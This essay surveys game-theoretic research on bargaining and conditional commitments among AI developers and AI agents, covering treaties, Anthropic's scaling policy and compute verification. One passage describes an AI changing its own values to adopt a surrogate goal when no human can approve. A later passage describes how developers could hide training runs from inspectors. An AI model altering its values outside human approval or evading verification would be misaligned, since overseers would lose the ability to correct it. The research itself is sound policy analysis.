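*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a strong army and one weak point. Its rival doesn't know where the weak point is and won't risk attacking the wrong place. Inspectors who assessed the army would also find the weak point, so the country keeps them out. The rival, thinking the army is probably weak, offers too little, and war follows. A developer would be in the same position if proving what its system can do also showed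 others how to copy or sabotage it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Before revealing anything, each party submits a binding rule that the others can read. The rule sets out whom the party will tell and what it will do next. If the rules match, all the parties disclose their information and do what they agreed to do given those facts. If one party's rule differs, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

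Birch could accept inspection if Alder first commits not to exploit what it learns, and to give Birch 45 if Birch's fallback is 40 and 15 if it is 10. Alder would then expect 73, compared with 66 from the low offer. Birch would get 5 more than its fallback either way, and the talks would never fail.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this method can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could get while the others were punishing it, including every efficient one. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem doesn't arise because a party can withhold its private information but can't falsify it, so nobody has to pay it to be honest.

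If each party waits for the other to disclose first, nobody will. DiGiovanni and Clifton get round this with program equilibrium, in which the parties submit computer programs that can read one another. With a small probability *ε*, the programs disclose and cooperate without checking, which stops the endless waiting. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

(1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1

times the largest payoff in the game. With *ε* at 1 per cent, that is about 2 per cent.

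The assumptions are demanding because commitments have to be binding and readable, disclosures have to be verifiable, and the parties must initially assign the same probabilities to what each other's secrets might be. A program's code may also reveal information its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could send copies of themselves into a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something forbidden. They acknowledge that current institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to make binding commitments. Honest disclosure also wouldn't determine which efficient outcome to aim for, so the parties would have to agree on one beforehand.

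### Demands that add up to too much

Suppose Alder and Birch have no secrets from each other. In the Nash demand game, each names the share it wants without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise they race, and Alder gets 30 and Birch gets 10.

Any two demands that add up to 100 are an equilibrium if each side gets at least its fallback. Two demands are also an equilibrium if both are so high that neither side could gain by lowering its own. Game theory therefore doesn't determine what Alder and Birch should ask for, and they may rely on their ideas of fairness instead.

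Those ideas can conflict. In the earlier case where Birch could receive at most 45, Nash's rule gave Alder 60 and Birch 40, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave them 68 and 32. If Alder follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Birch follows Nash's, they demand 108 in total and end up racing, even though both rules are reasonable and each developer asks only for what it considers fair.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies this problem in AI systems. Torges cites this work in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* as evidence that even systems trained with the same procedure can learn incompatible rules because of initial random differences.

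People raised in different societies also bargain differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Torges cites experiments in which Western students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A party could avoid clashes by accepting every offer, but its rivals could then take almost everything.

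### The rush to commit first

If one party binds itself to a high demand, its rival must either accept or race. Suppose Alder and Birch are equals, and racing is worth 20 to each. Each must decide whether to lock in a demand for 70 or stay flexible before seeing the other's choice.

| | Birch stays flexible | Birch locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Alder locks in 70** | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

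Alder does better by locking in as long as it thinks Birch is less than two-thirds likely to lock in. If each developer thinks this about the other, both lock in and race.

Better technology for making binding promises could make talks more dangerous. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of whatever they are dividing. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out. They could promise to back down if the demands clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit such a promise by asking for more.

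*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this might happen among AI systems, though much of the reasoning applies to any party that can bind itself. The model has two phases. In the first, each party can commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. It can also prepare by thinking or improving its ability to make commitments, and it can open or close channels for learning of the other's commitments. In the second phase, which begins once each party knows the full procedure the other will follow, they exchange demands and say what they will do if the talks fail.

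Alder can have good reason to close the channel through which it would learn about Birch's commitments. If Birch knows the channel is closed, it gains nothing by making a commitment to frighten Alder. But Birch can also close its own channel, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

In DiGiovanni's model, the process need not end in an equilibrium, because parties may commit based on mistaken beliefs about each other. If Alder and Birch both lock in 70 because each expects the other to stay flexible, each has acted sensibly given its own belief. Once they learn the truth, each would do better by backing down, but by then neither can.

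DiGiovanni leaves out private information and commitments that others only partly believe, and doesn't expect them to change which remedies are most promising. Both factors could still make clashes more frequent. For example, a developer that misjudges its rival's fallback may lock in a demand that the rival would never have accepted.

### Making a clash less harmful

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for ways to limit the damage from failed talks without settling whose demand is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done.

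In one example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each has a commission that decides whether to demand the desert or hold back, and if both demand it, their armies fight. The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can jointly instruct each commission to send its leader without an army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war. The parliaments could enforce this through the commissions' pay.

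| | Original result | What the commissions now act on | What the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both hold back** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions act on the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have caused a war, each country now gets 1 instead of losing 3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to predict how often the commissions will demand the desert to see that agreeing is safe for both countries. Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would be open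 to invasion.

In a research agenda, DiGiovanni suggests a similar agreement in which, if talks fail, the parties simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Two developers could likewise simulate a race, provided their negotiators still bargained as if failure would start a real one.

### Threats against something harmless

A surrogate goal lets one party do something similar by changing only its own negotiator. Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

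*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for a business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob could tell the agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be as likely to work. If the agent refused and Alice burned the money, Bob would lose nothing. To give Alice a reason to switch threats, Bob could make the agent mind the burning very slightly more than the advertisements.

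Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, across 101 scenarios. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better, in which the model checked for a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and answered that threat in a fresh context that need not mention surrogate goals. Further training on examples matched the intended responses slightly better, but it also changed the model's behaviour more in situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat.

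Alice has to believe that the agent will give in to the new threat as readily as to the old one. Bob has to believe that the agent won't give in more often and that Alice won't demand more. In the desert example, each parliament has to believe that the commissions will follow their instructions and play games with the same structure in the same way.

### What could go wrong with the remedy

A party that expects failure to do little harm may bargain harder. Suppose a clash between Alder and Birch led to a harmless settlement worth 45 to each instead of a race worth 20. A negotiator who expected this would always lock in a demand for 70, which would yield 70 rather than 50 if the other side didn't do the same, and 45 rather than 30 if it did. DiGiovanni therefore expects parties to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead their rivals to demand more. One possible test is whether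 a rival demands the same as it would have if they had refused to join. It may be hard to prove what the rival would otherwise have demanded, especially if it has known about the arrangement for years.

DiGiovanni also reports Oesterheld's objection that an agreement may be better than one particular way of bargaining without being the best alternative to it. For example, instead of agreeing to the new instructions, one parliament might try ordering its commission to demand the desert in all circumstances.

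The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses this through renegotiation, in which the parties keep their original demands but look for a less harmful outcome if those demands clash. DiGiovanni's agenda describes conditions under which each party would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. That guarantee would help if failure meant a war worse than surrender, but it wouldn't help Birch if surrender left Birch with nothing, because even the race is worth 10 to Birch.

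Payments can create a harmless substitute for conflict in some games that otherwise have none. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game in which two players lose 9 each if both refuse to give way, and share 6 after any other result. The players could use tokens in place of real moves and promise that if neither gives way, they will take a peaceful outcome worth 6 but pay an outsider 24. They would still lose 18 between them, so they would have the same reasons to give way as in the original game.

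The players can sell the right to that payment in advance and split the price. An outsider who expects each player to hold firm one time in six would value it at two-thirds. As long as the sale doesn't change how they play, it makes both players better off, whatever their strategies.

In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. It also tended to make choosing among those improvements harder, since the payments were something else to divide.

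### Settling the rules before the systems negotiate

Torges argues that neither greater intelligence nor good values would be enough to ensure that AI systems bargaining for developers reached a deal. Both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it. Two capable systems with different ideas of fairness would have to choose which idea to use, and every choice would favour one side. They would need another rule to settle that dispute, and could disagree about that rule too.

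Torges thinks developers are better placed to agree on a bargaining rule because they know less about which rule will favour them. A developer that can't tell has little reason to fight over the choice, but it can already see that a clash would be terrible. People also tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about gaining a slightly larger share. Developers could build one joint system, or give their separate systems compatible training and common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. Torges expects compatible systems to be easier to arrange and largely self-enforcing, since a developer that departed from the common rule would risk a clash that hurt it too.

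This argument is strongest early on. Once Alder knows that Birch faces a limit of 45, it knows that it would do better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Torges also concedes that a developer releasing a series of systems might accept some early failures to push its rival towards the rule the developer prefers.

Developers could also close off good options by accident. For example, DiGiovanni describes a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve one. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for that case.

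Torges proposes that companies let their systems negotiate with each other in tests before release, which could reveal incompatible rules while they are still easy to change. But if each new system had to be compatible with those already in use, the first developer to release one would set the rules for the rest, which would give everyone another reason to hurry.

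## Promises that depend on other parties' promises

Even when two developers have settled their terms, neither wants to be the first to slow down. In the first game between Alder and Birch, a developer that paced alone got 30, while each got 50 if both raced. A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if specified other parties make or keep a matching one. For example, each developer could sign a binding contract to pace that takes effect only if the other signs too.

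| | Birch signs | Birch refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder signs** | 60, 60 | 50, 50 |
| **Alder refuses** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

With this condition, neither developer has to pace while the other races. Alder gains 10 by signing if Birch signs and loses nothing if Birch refuses, so it can sign first without having to guess what Birch will do. But a developer that signed and then raced in secret would still get 70, so the parties have to enforce the contract.

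### What the text has to settle

The contract must specify who has to join. A list of names is clear, but it leaves out any developer that reaches the frontier later. A test, such as owning more than a certain amount of compute, covers newcomers but is easier to dispute.

A conditional promise also needs a trigger, and someone to decide whether it has occurred. If the trigger is a set number of signatures, anyone can check it, but a trigger such as "dangerous capability" calls for judgement. A developer that judges its own case can escape its promise by never concluding that the trigger has occurred.

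The parties must also decide how long the promise lasts. A short pause may end before safety research has caught up, but few developers would agree to a permanent one. If everyone knows the end date, each developer can spend the pause preparing to race when it ends.

Last, the agreement must specify how a party can leave. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that a country has to comply with a treaty only while it belongs to it. If a country can leave without penalty, punishing violations achieves little. Canada was far above its emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when it gave a year's notice in 2011, and it left without penalty. For AI, the notice period should be at least as long as the other developers need to restart work they have stopped, so that the party that leaves doesn't get a head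 start.

### Contracts and treaties that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have pledged. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, and charge nobody if a project misses its target. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town at 3. If both clean their towns, each gets 30,000 in value. If both give to climate change, each gets 40,000, but a fund that gave alone would get only 20,000. Each fund could safely make its climate donation conditional on the other's.

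Such a contract can still fail if everyone expects it to, because signing then makes no difference. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that the organiser pay a small bonus to those who signed if too few others did. With a bonus of 1, Alder would get 51 by signing even if Birch refused. Both would therefore sign, and the organiser would pay nothing. The organiser would need enough money for the developers to believe the offer.

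Treaties use entry-into-force thresholds for the same purpose. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had together produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

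The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so it is still not in force. Naming the essential parties stops a treaty from starting without them, but it also gives each of them a veto. Requiring only a certain number of ratifications avoids the veto, but may bring in only countries that hardly matter. An AI treaty could instead weight ratifications by each country's share of the world's compute, as the Montreal Protocol did by consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

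### Why only three of five may stay

Any treaty that states can leave has to make staying worthwhile. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled how many countries would remain in an agreement that no outside party can enforce. In a simple version with illustrative numbers, five developers each choose whether to show restraint. A developer that does so loses 2.5 and gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* developers show restraint, each of them gets *k* − 2.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

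One developer acting alone would lose 1.5, two acting together would lose 0.5 each, and three would gain 0.5 each. If one of the three left, the other two would stop because they would each lose 0.5 by continuing, and the one that left would drop from 0.5 to 0. All three therefore stay. The two outsiders are free riders, since they get 3 each without acting. An outsider that joined would get only 1.5.

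A group of four doesn't last. Each member gets 1.5 but would get 3 by leaving, because the remaining three would still gain by carrying on. A member of a group of five could likewise raise its payoff from 2.5 to 4 by leaving. Only a group of three lasts, and everyone would rather be one of the two outside it.

The next table changes the cost of restraint and keeps the benefit at 1.

| Cost of restraint | Size of group that holds | Total gain if all five restrain | Total gain with this group | Share achieved |
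|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 2 | 17.5 | 7 | 40% |
| **2.5** | 3 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 60% |
| **3.5** | 4 | 7.5 | 6 | 80% |
| **4.5** | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |

When the cost of restraint is low, developers have the most to gain from a full agreement but achieve the smallest share of that gain, because a small group will keep restraining itself without the rest. The share shrinks further as the number of developers grows. With 20 developers and a cost of 2.5, the stable group still has three members, and the share falls to 15 per cent. Barrett likewise concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

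Each of the three members stays because the group would collapse without it. A threshold of five gives every developer the same reason to sign only if the others would abandon the agreement when one refuses. In that case, a developer gets 2.5 by signing with the other four and 0 by refusing. But if one refuses, the other four could drop the threshold and go ahead, getting 1.5 each while the one that refused gets 4. Barrett stresses that countries do renegotiate, and did so several times with the Montreal Protocol in its first decade. A threshold of three doesn't have this weakness, because two developers would lose by going ahead without a third.

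Members can also penalise outsiders. In the example, an outsider always gives up 1.5 by joining a group of three or more, so any larger penalty for staying out would bring in all five. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries outside the treaty. Barrett thinks the ban was credible because members feared that production would otherwise move to those countries. Penalties often hurt those who impose them, though, and outsiders can easily ignore a threat that would hurt its maker too much. Barrett (2008) later argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, a paper on the Kyoto Protocol, that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

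AI may differ from pollution, where each country that cuts its emissions helps a little whatever the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the AI race, the danger depends on the most capable developer, so four developers that slow down gain little safety if a fifth keeps advancing. Suppose each developer still loses 2.5 by showing restraint, but each gains 5 only if all five do. A developer that left would lose that 5 along with everyone else, so all five would stay unless racing alone was worth more to one of them than 2.5, the net gain from staying.

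The threshold should therefore depend on which parties could defeat the agreement on their own. A treaty could start without a developer that is far behind, but it would need every developer at or near the frontier. Those developers would know they were needed and could demand concessions for signing, as Russia did.

### Programs that read each other

Parties can make their promises conditional with unusual precision by writing them as computer programs. Suppose Alder and Birch each submit a program that will decide, once, whether to pace or race, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. Alder's program paces if Birch's program is identical to it, and races otherwise. If Birch submits the same program, both pace and get 60. If Birch submits anything else, it gets at most 50. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the two cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma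 without a court or any threat of later punishment.

This is the simplest case of program equilibrium, which DiGiovanni and Clifton apply to disclosing secrets. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, named program equilibrium in 2004, though Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea back to the 1980s. They also point out that the simplest case is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would race against each other.

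More tolerant versions look at what the other program does. Some pace if they can prove mathematically that the other will pace too. Oesterheld proposed a simpler one in 2019. It paces 1 per cent of the time without checking, much as DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs do, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its decision. Two such programs would need 100 runs on average to reach a decision, and both would then pace. A program that always raced against this one would average 50.2, below the 60 it would get by cooperating.

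The nearest human counterpart is a published rule that outsiders can audit. A developer could announce that it will slow down if its rivals adopt matching rules, and let auditors check that it follows its own. But Birch reads the same code that will make Alder's decision, whereas a company's policy describes what its managers intend to do, and they may interpret it differently or ignore it. A board can also amend the policy after rivals have relied on it. And a rival that reads the policy still can't see the unreleased models and test results it applies to. Auditors can help with this last problem, but it would take a contract or a law to stop a board from amending the policy.

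### A model in which developers may refuse to promise

Governments could punish every developer that cuts corners, whether or not it has promised anything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this with punishing only developers that break their promises.

In the model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything. Two developers that finish together split the prize. Each developer's payoff is its average per round, so finishing sooner is worth more.

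If we ignore the small profits along the way, two safe developers each earn half the prize divided by the time they take to win it. Two unsafe developers each earn *s*(1 − *p*) times as much, so both do better by being unsafe if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But a safe developer loses the race to an unsafe one, so developers may abandon safety even when *p* is higher. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, and find three regions.

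| Chance of disaster | When *s* = 1.5 | Better for both | Where copying leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1 − 1/*s*** | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Between the two limits** | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Above 1 − 1/(3*s*)** | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle region needs a remedy. Han and colleagues let each pair of developers agree to be safe before the race, and gave developers five strategies. One type refuses to promise and openly takes risks, while a second refuses but is safe anyway. A third promises and then cheats. The other two keep their promise if the other side also makes one, and are unsafe otherwise. One of these two punishes cheats, which slows down both the cheat and the punisher, and the other leaves the punishing to others.

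In a simulated population of 100, open risk-takers dominated when the chance of disaster was low. In the lower part of the middle region, the conditional developers that punished cheats took over. They beat the open risk-takers because they also took risks when they had no partner, so nobody could exploit them. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without any promise. When punishing a cheat also did the punisher a lot of harm, some cheats survived.

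Punishing every unsafe developer worked less well. If punishers could impose a large penalty at little loss to themselves, punishment suppressed risk-taking even where risk-taking was better for both. If punishers lost a lot by punishing, too many developers in the middle region remained unsafe. Results were similar when an outside institution punished them. Han and colleagues see a practical advantage in voluntary promises, because a regulator wouldn't have to know in advance how dangerous the technology is.

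This advantage depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses anything, which is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the disaster were a loss of control over AI, it would also hurt the rival and everyone outside the race, and a right to refuse the promise would be much harder to defend. The model also assumes that a partner always notices cheating and that developers learn by copying each other over many races, though the race to AGI may happen only once.

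An earlier research agenda by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, mentions that developers could slow down a cheating rival by refusing to share knowledge with it or by damaging its reputation so that it can't recruit. It also mentions cyberattacks, which would be a dangerous way to enforce a safety agreement.

### Triggers that nobody can pin down

AI developers' safety policies are the closest they have come to making conditional promises in public. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. In a typical policy, a company states which safeguards it will adopt if its models reach a given level of capability.

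One of these levels is the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and Anthropic says its threshold for this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold in April and July. One way to meet the July version is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research.

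Outside evaluators thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Figures in a private version of the report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A rival whose promise depended on this threshold could not have known in July whether it was bound.

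Keeping evidence secret limits how much outside judges can help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

A company also has a reason not to notice that a promise has been triggered if keeping it would be burdensome. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold could have required expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this incentive as one reason for changing the policy.

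### Waiting for the others to move

Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of promises that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will** | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
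| **Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| **A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The most demanding promises have the hardest conditions to meet. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions have been met.

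Anthropic's second promise depends on what its competitors have already done, so somebody else has to act first. If every developer adopted only that promise, nobody would have strong safeguards, so nobody's condition would be met, and all of them could race without breaking their word. An assurance contract avoids this deadlock because it depends on the other parties' signatures, and all the promises take effect at once.

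The same problem affects the pacing proposals of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing for its stock market listing that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the other steps to apply across the industry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes pausing research first to show China that the offer is serious, then negotiating, and resuming only if the talks fail. That would break the deadlock, but whoever paused first would lose some of its lead while waiting for an answer.

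Developers could limit that loss by taking turns making small cuts. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that the cuts must come in an order that never gives either side a reason to stop partway, and that such an order doesn't always exist.

### Promises that change under pressure

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April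 2025.

Exceptions like these can spread a failure from one company to the next. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, a second may relax its own in response, and a third may then do the same, each truthfully saying it is responding to a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund note that the old promise had also been conditional. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could lower if its competitors fell short. For future, more dangerous models, it now starts with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, it now keeps the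 weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strict ones.

Many people had believed the old promise was firm. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding on the company. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct this impression. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they never expected the company to pause and would rather it were honest about that. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in return.

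Honesty makes Anthropic's policy more believable but not more binding. The company's board can approve a new version after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. A competitor that had slowed down because it relied on the old version might get no warning.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current. The company had paused releases without restoring its old promise to pause training, and it could presumably end the pause whenever it chose.

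## Checking that the other side complies

Birch can make its restraint depend on Alder's only if it can find out what Alder is doing. Verification means checking that another party is keeping its side of an agreement. When Anthropic called in 2026 for a way to pause AI development jointly, it said each developer would need to confirm that the others had stopped. It also warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Quartz reported.

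How hard the checking is depends on the promise.

| Promise | What the other side must check | What it can see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on training compute** | How many chips the developer has and what they computed | Buildings, power supplies and chip purchases, but not the computations |
| **Pause** | That no forbidden training is going on anywhere | Idle data centres, if the developer switches them off |
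| **Safety standard** | That the developer ran the tests properly, on the model it really uses | What the developer chooses to publish |
| **Limit on AI-driven research** | How much of the research AI does, and how much faster progress is as a result | Released models, after a delay |

Although a pause is easy to define, it is hard to prove that a developer or state is keeping to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a state can demonstrate an AI capability but can't easily show that it has no secret project. Developers could make a pause visible by shutting down their data centres, but they would probably want to keep using the chips there to serve customers.

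Each side has a finite number of chips, so inspectors can work out how large a secret project could be. If Birch owns 100,000 chips and can account for the work of 95,000, a secret project can use at most 5,000 of them. Inspectors have no similar input to count when they check compliance with a safety standard or a limit on AI-driven research.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks at how to locate compute, check that nobody is using it for a large training run, and check that test results are authentic. It uses a compute limit as a stand-in for a rule against dangerous development because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. A compute limit is the easiest promise to check, but it is only loosely related to the danger.

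### Counting chips and data centres

Very few companies supply advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Governments could record chips as they leave the factory and send inspectors to confirm that they are where their owners say. Satellite images could help reveal undeclared data centres.

Governments could start inspecting data-centre hardware now. The main cost is labour, because there are so many chips to check. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could check all the hardware in a data centre once and then recheck small samples, but could not keep inspecting everything.

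A register would miss chips made in a secret factory and might miss those sold before it began. The best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty would have to cover them or limit what they can do. Even with a perfect count, Birch would not know whether Alder's chips were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

### Checking what the chips have computed

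In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training after the fact. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in its memory. The developer would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their fingerprints, and ask the developer to show which recorded run had produced them. They could repeat parts of that run to test whether the record was genuine.

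Sampling works because a large training run needs many chips. If a forbidden run used a fraction *f* of a developer's chips, and each of those chips saved a fingerprint, inspectors who checked *n* chips at random would find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95 per cent chance of catching a run that uses 1 per cent of a developer's chips, whether the developer owns a hundred thousand chips or ten million. To have the same chance of catching a run that uses 0.1 per cent, they would have to check about 3,000.

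Today's chips can't save these fingerprints. Harack and colleagues call the feature speculative and mostly set the scheme aside for that reason, although it was the main inspiration for their report. Adding any new reporting mechanism to AI chips might need the help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden something in the design, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

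They prefer two other ways to check compliance. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets a chip prove what program it ran without revealing the data. Alternatively, engineers could attach separate monitoring devices to a data centre's network. These devices could use older chips, which the two sides could manufacture together or test for themselves.

Either way, the equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that tie the developer to a particular piece of data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the codes, check it against the rules, and release only the result.

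Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design and install monitoring devices in as little as several months, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing so on a large scale are unknown. They also want more research on whether confidential computing could withstand a very sophisticated attack. They judge that states can already verify agreements to pool chips in a joint project, but can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute. They think states could verify those rules after five years of serious effort, but that rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be only partly verifiable.

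### When a developer needs less compute, or hides it

A compute limit gets looser as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year, after three years a developer within the limit can train a model that would take eight times the limit today. A treaty could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to cover more and smaller data centres.

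Some evidence already suggests that monitoring training compute isn't enough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an inspector who measured only that growth would have missed the speed-up.

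A developer could also spread one training run across many small data centres, or disguise it as a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues assume that this would work with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals don't depend on it being impractical. They suggest that inspectors could check small jobs at random. If inspectors checked 1 per cent of all jobs, they would almost certainly pick at least one of the thousand, though they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger training run. Random checks also wouldn't cover a data centre that the developer hasn't declared.

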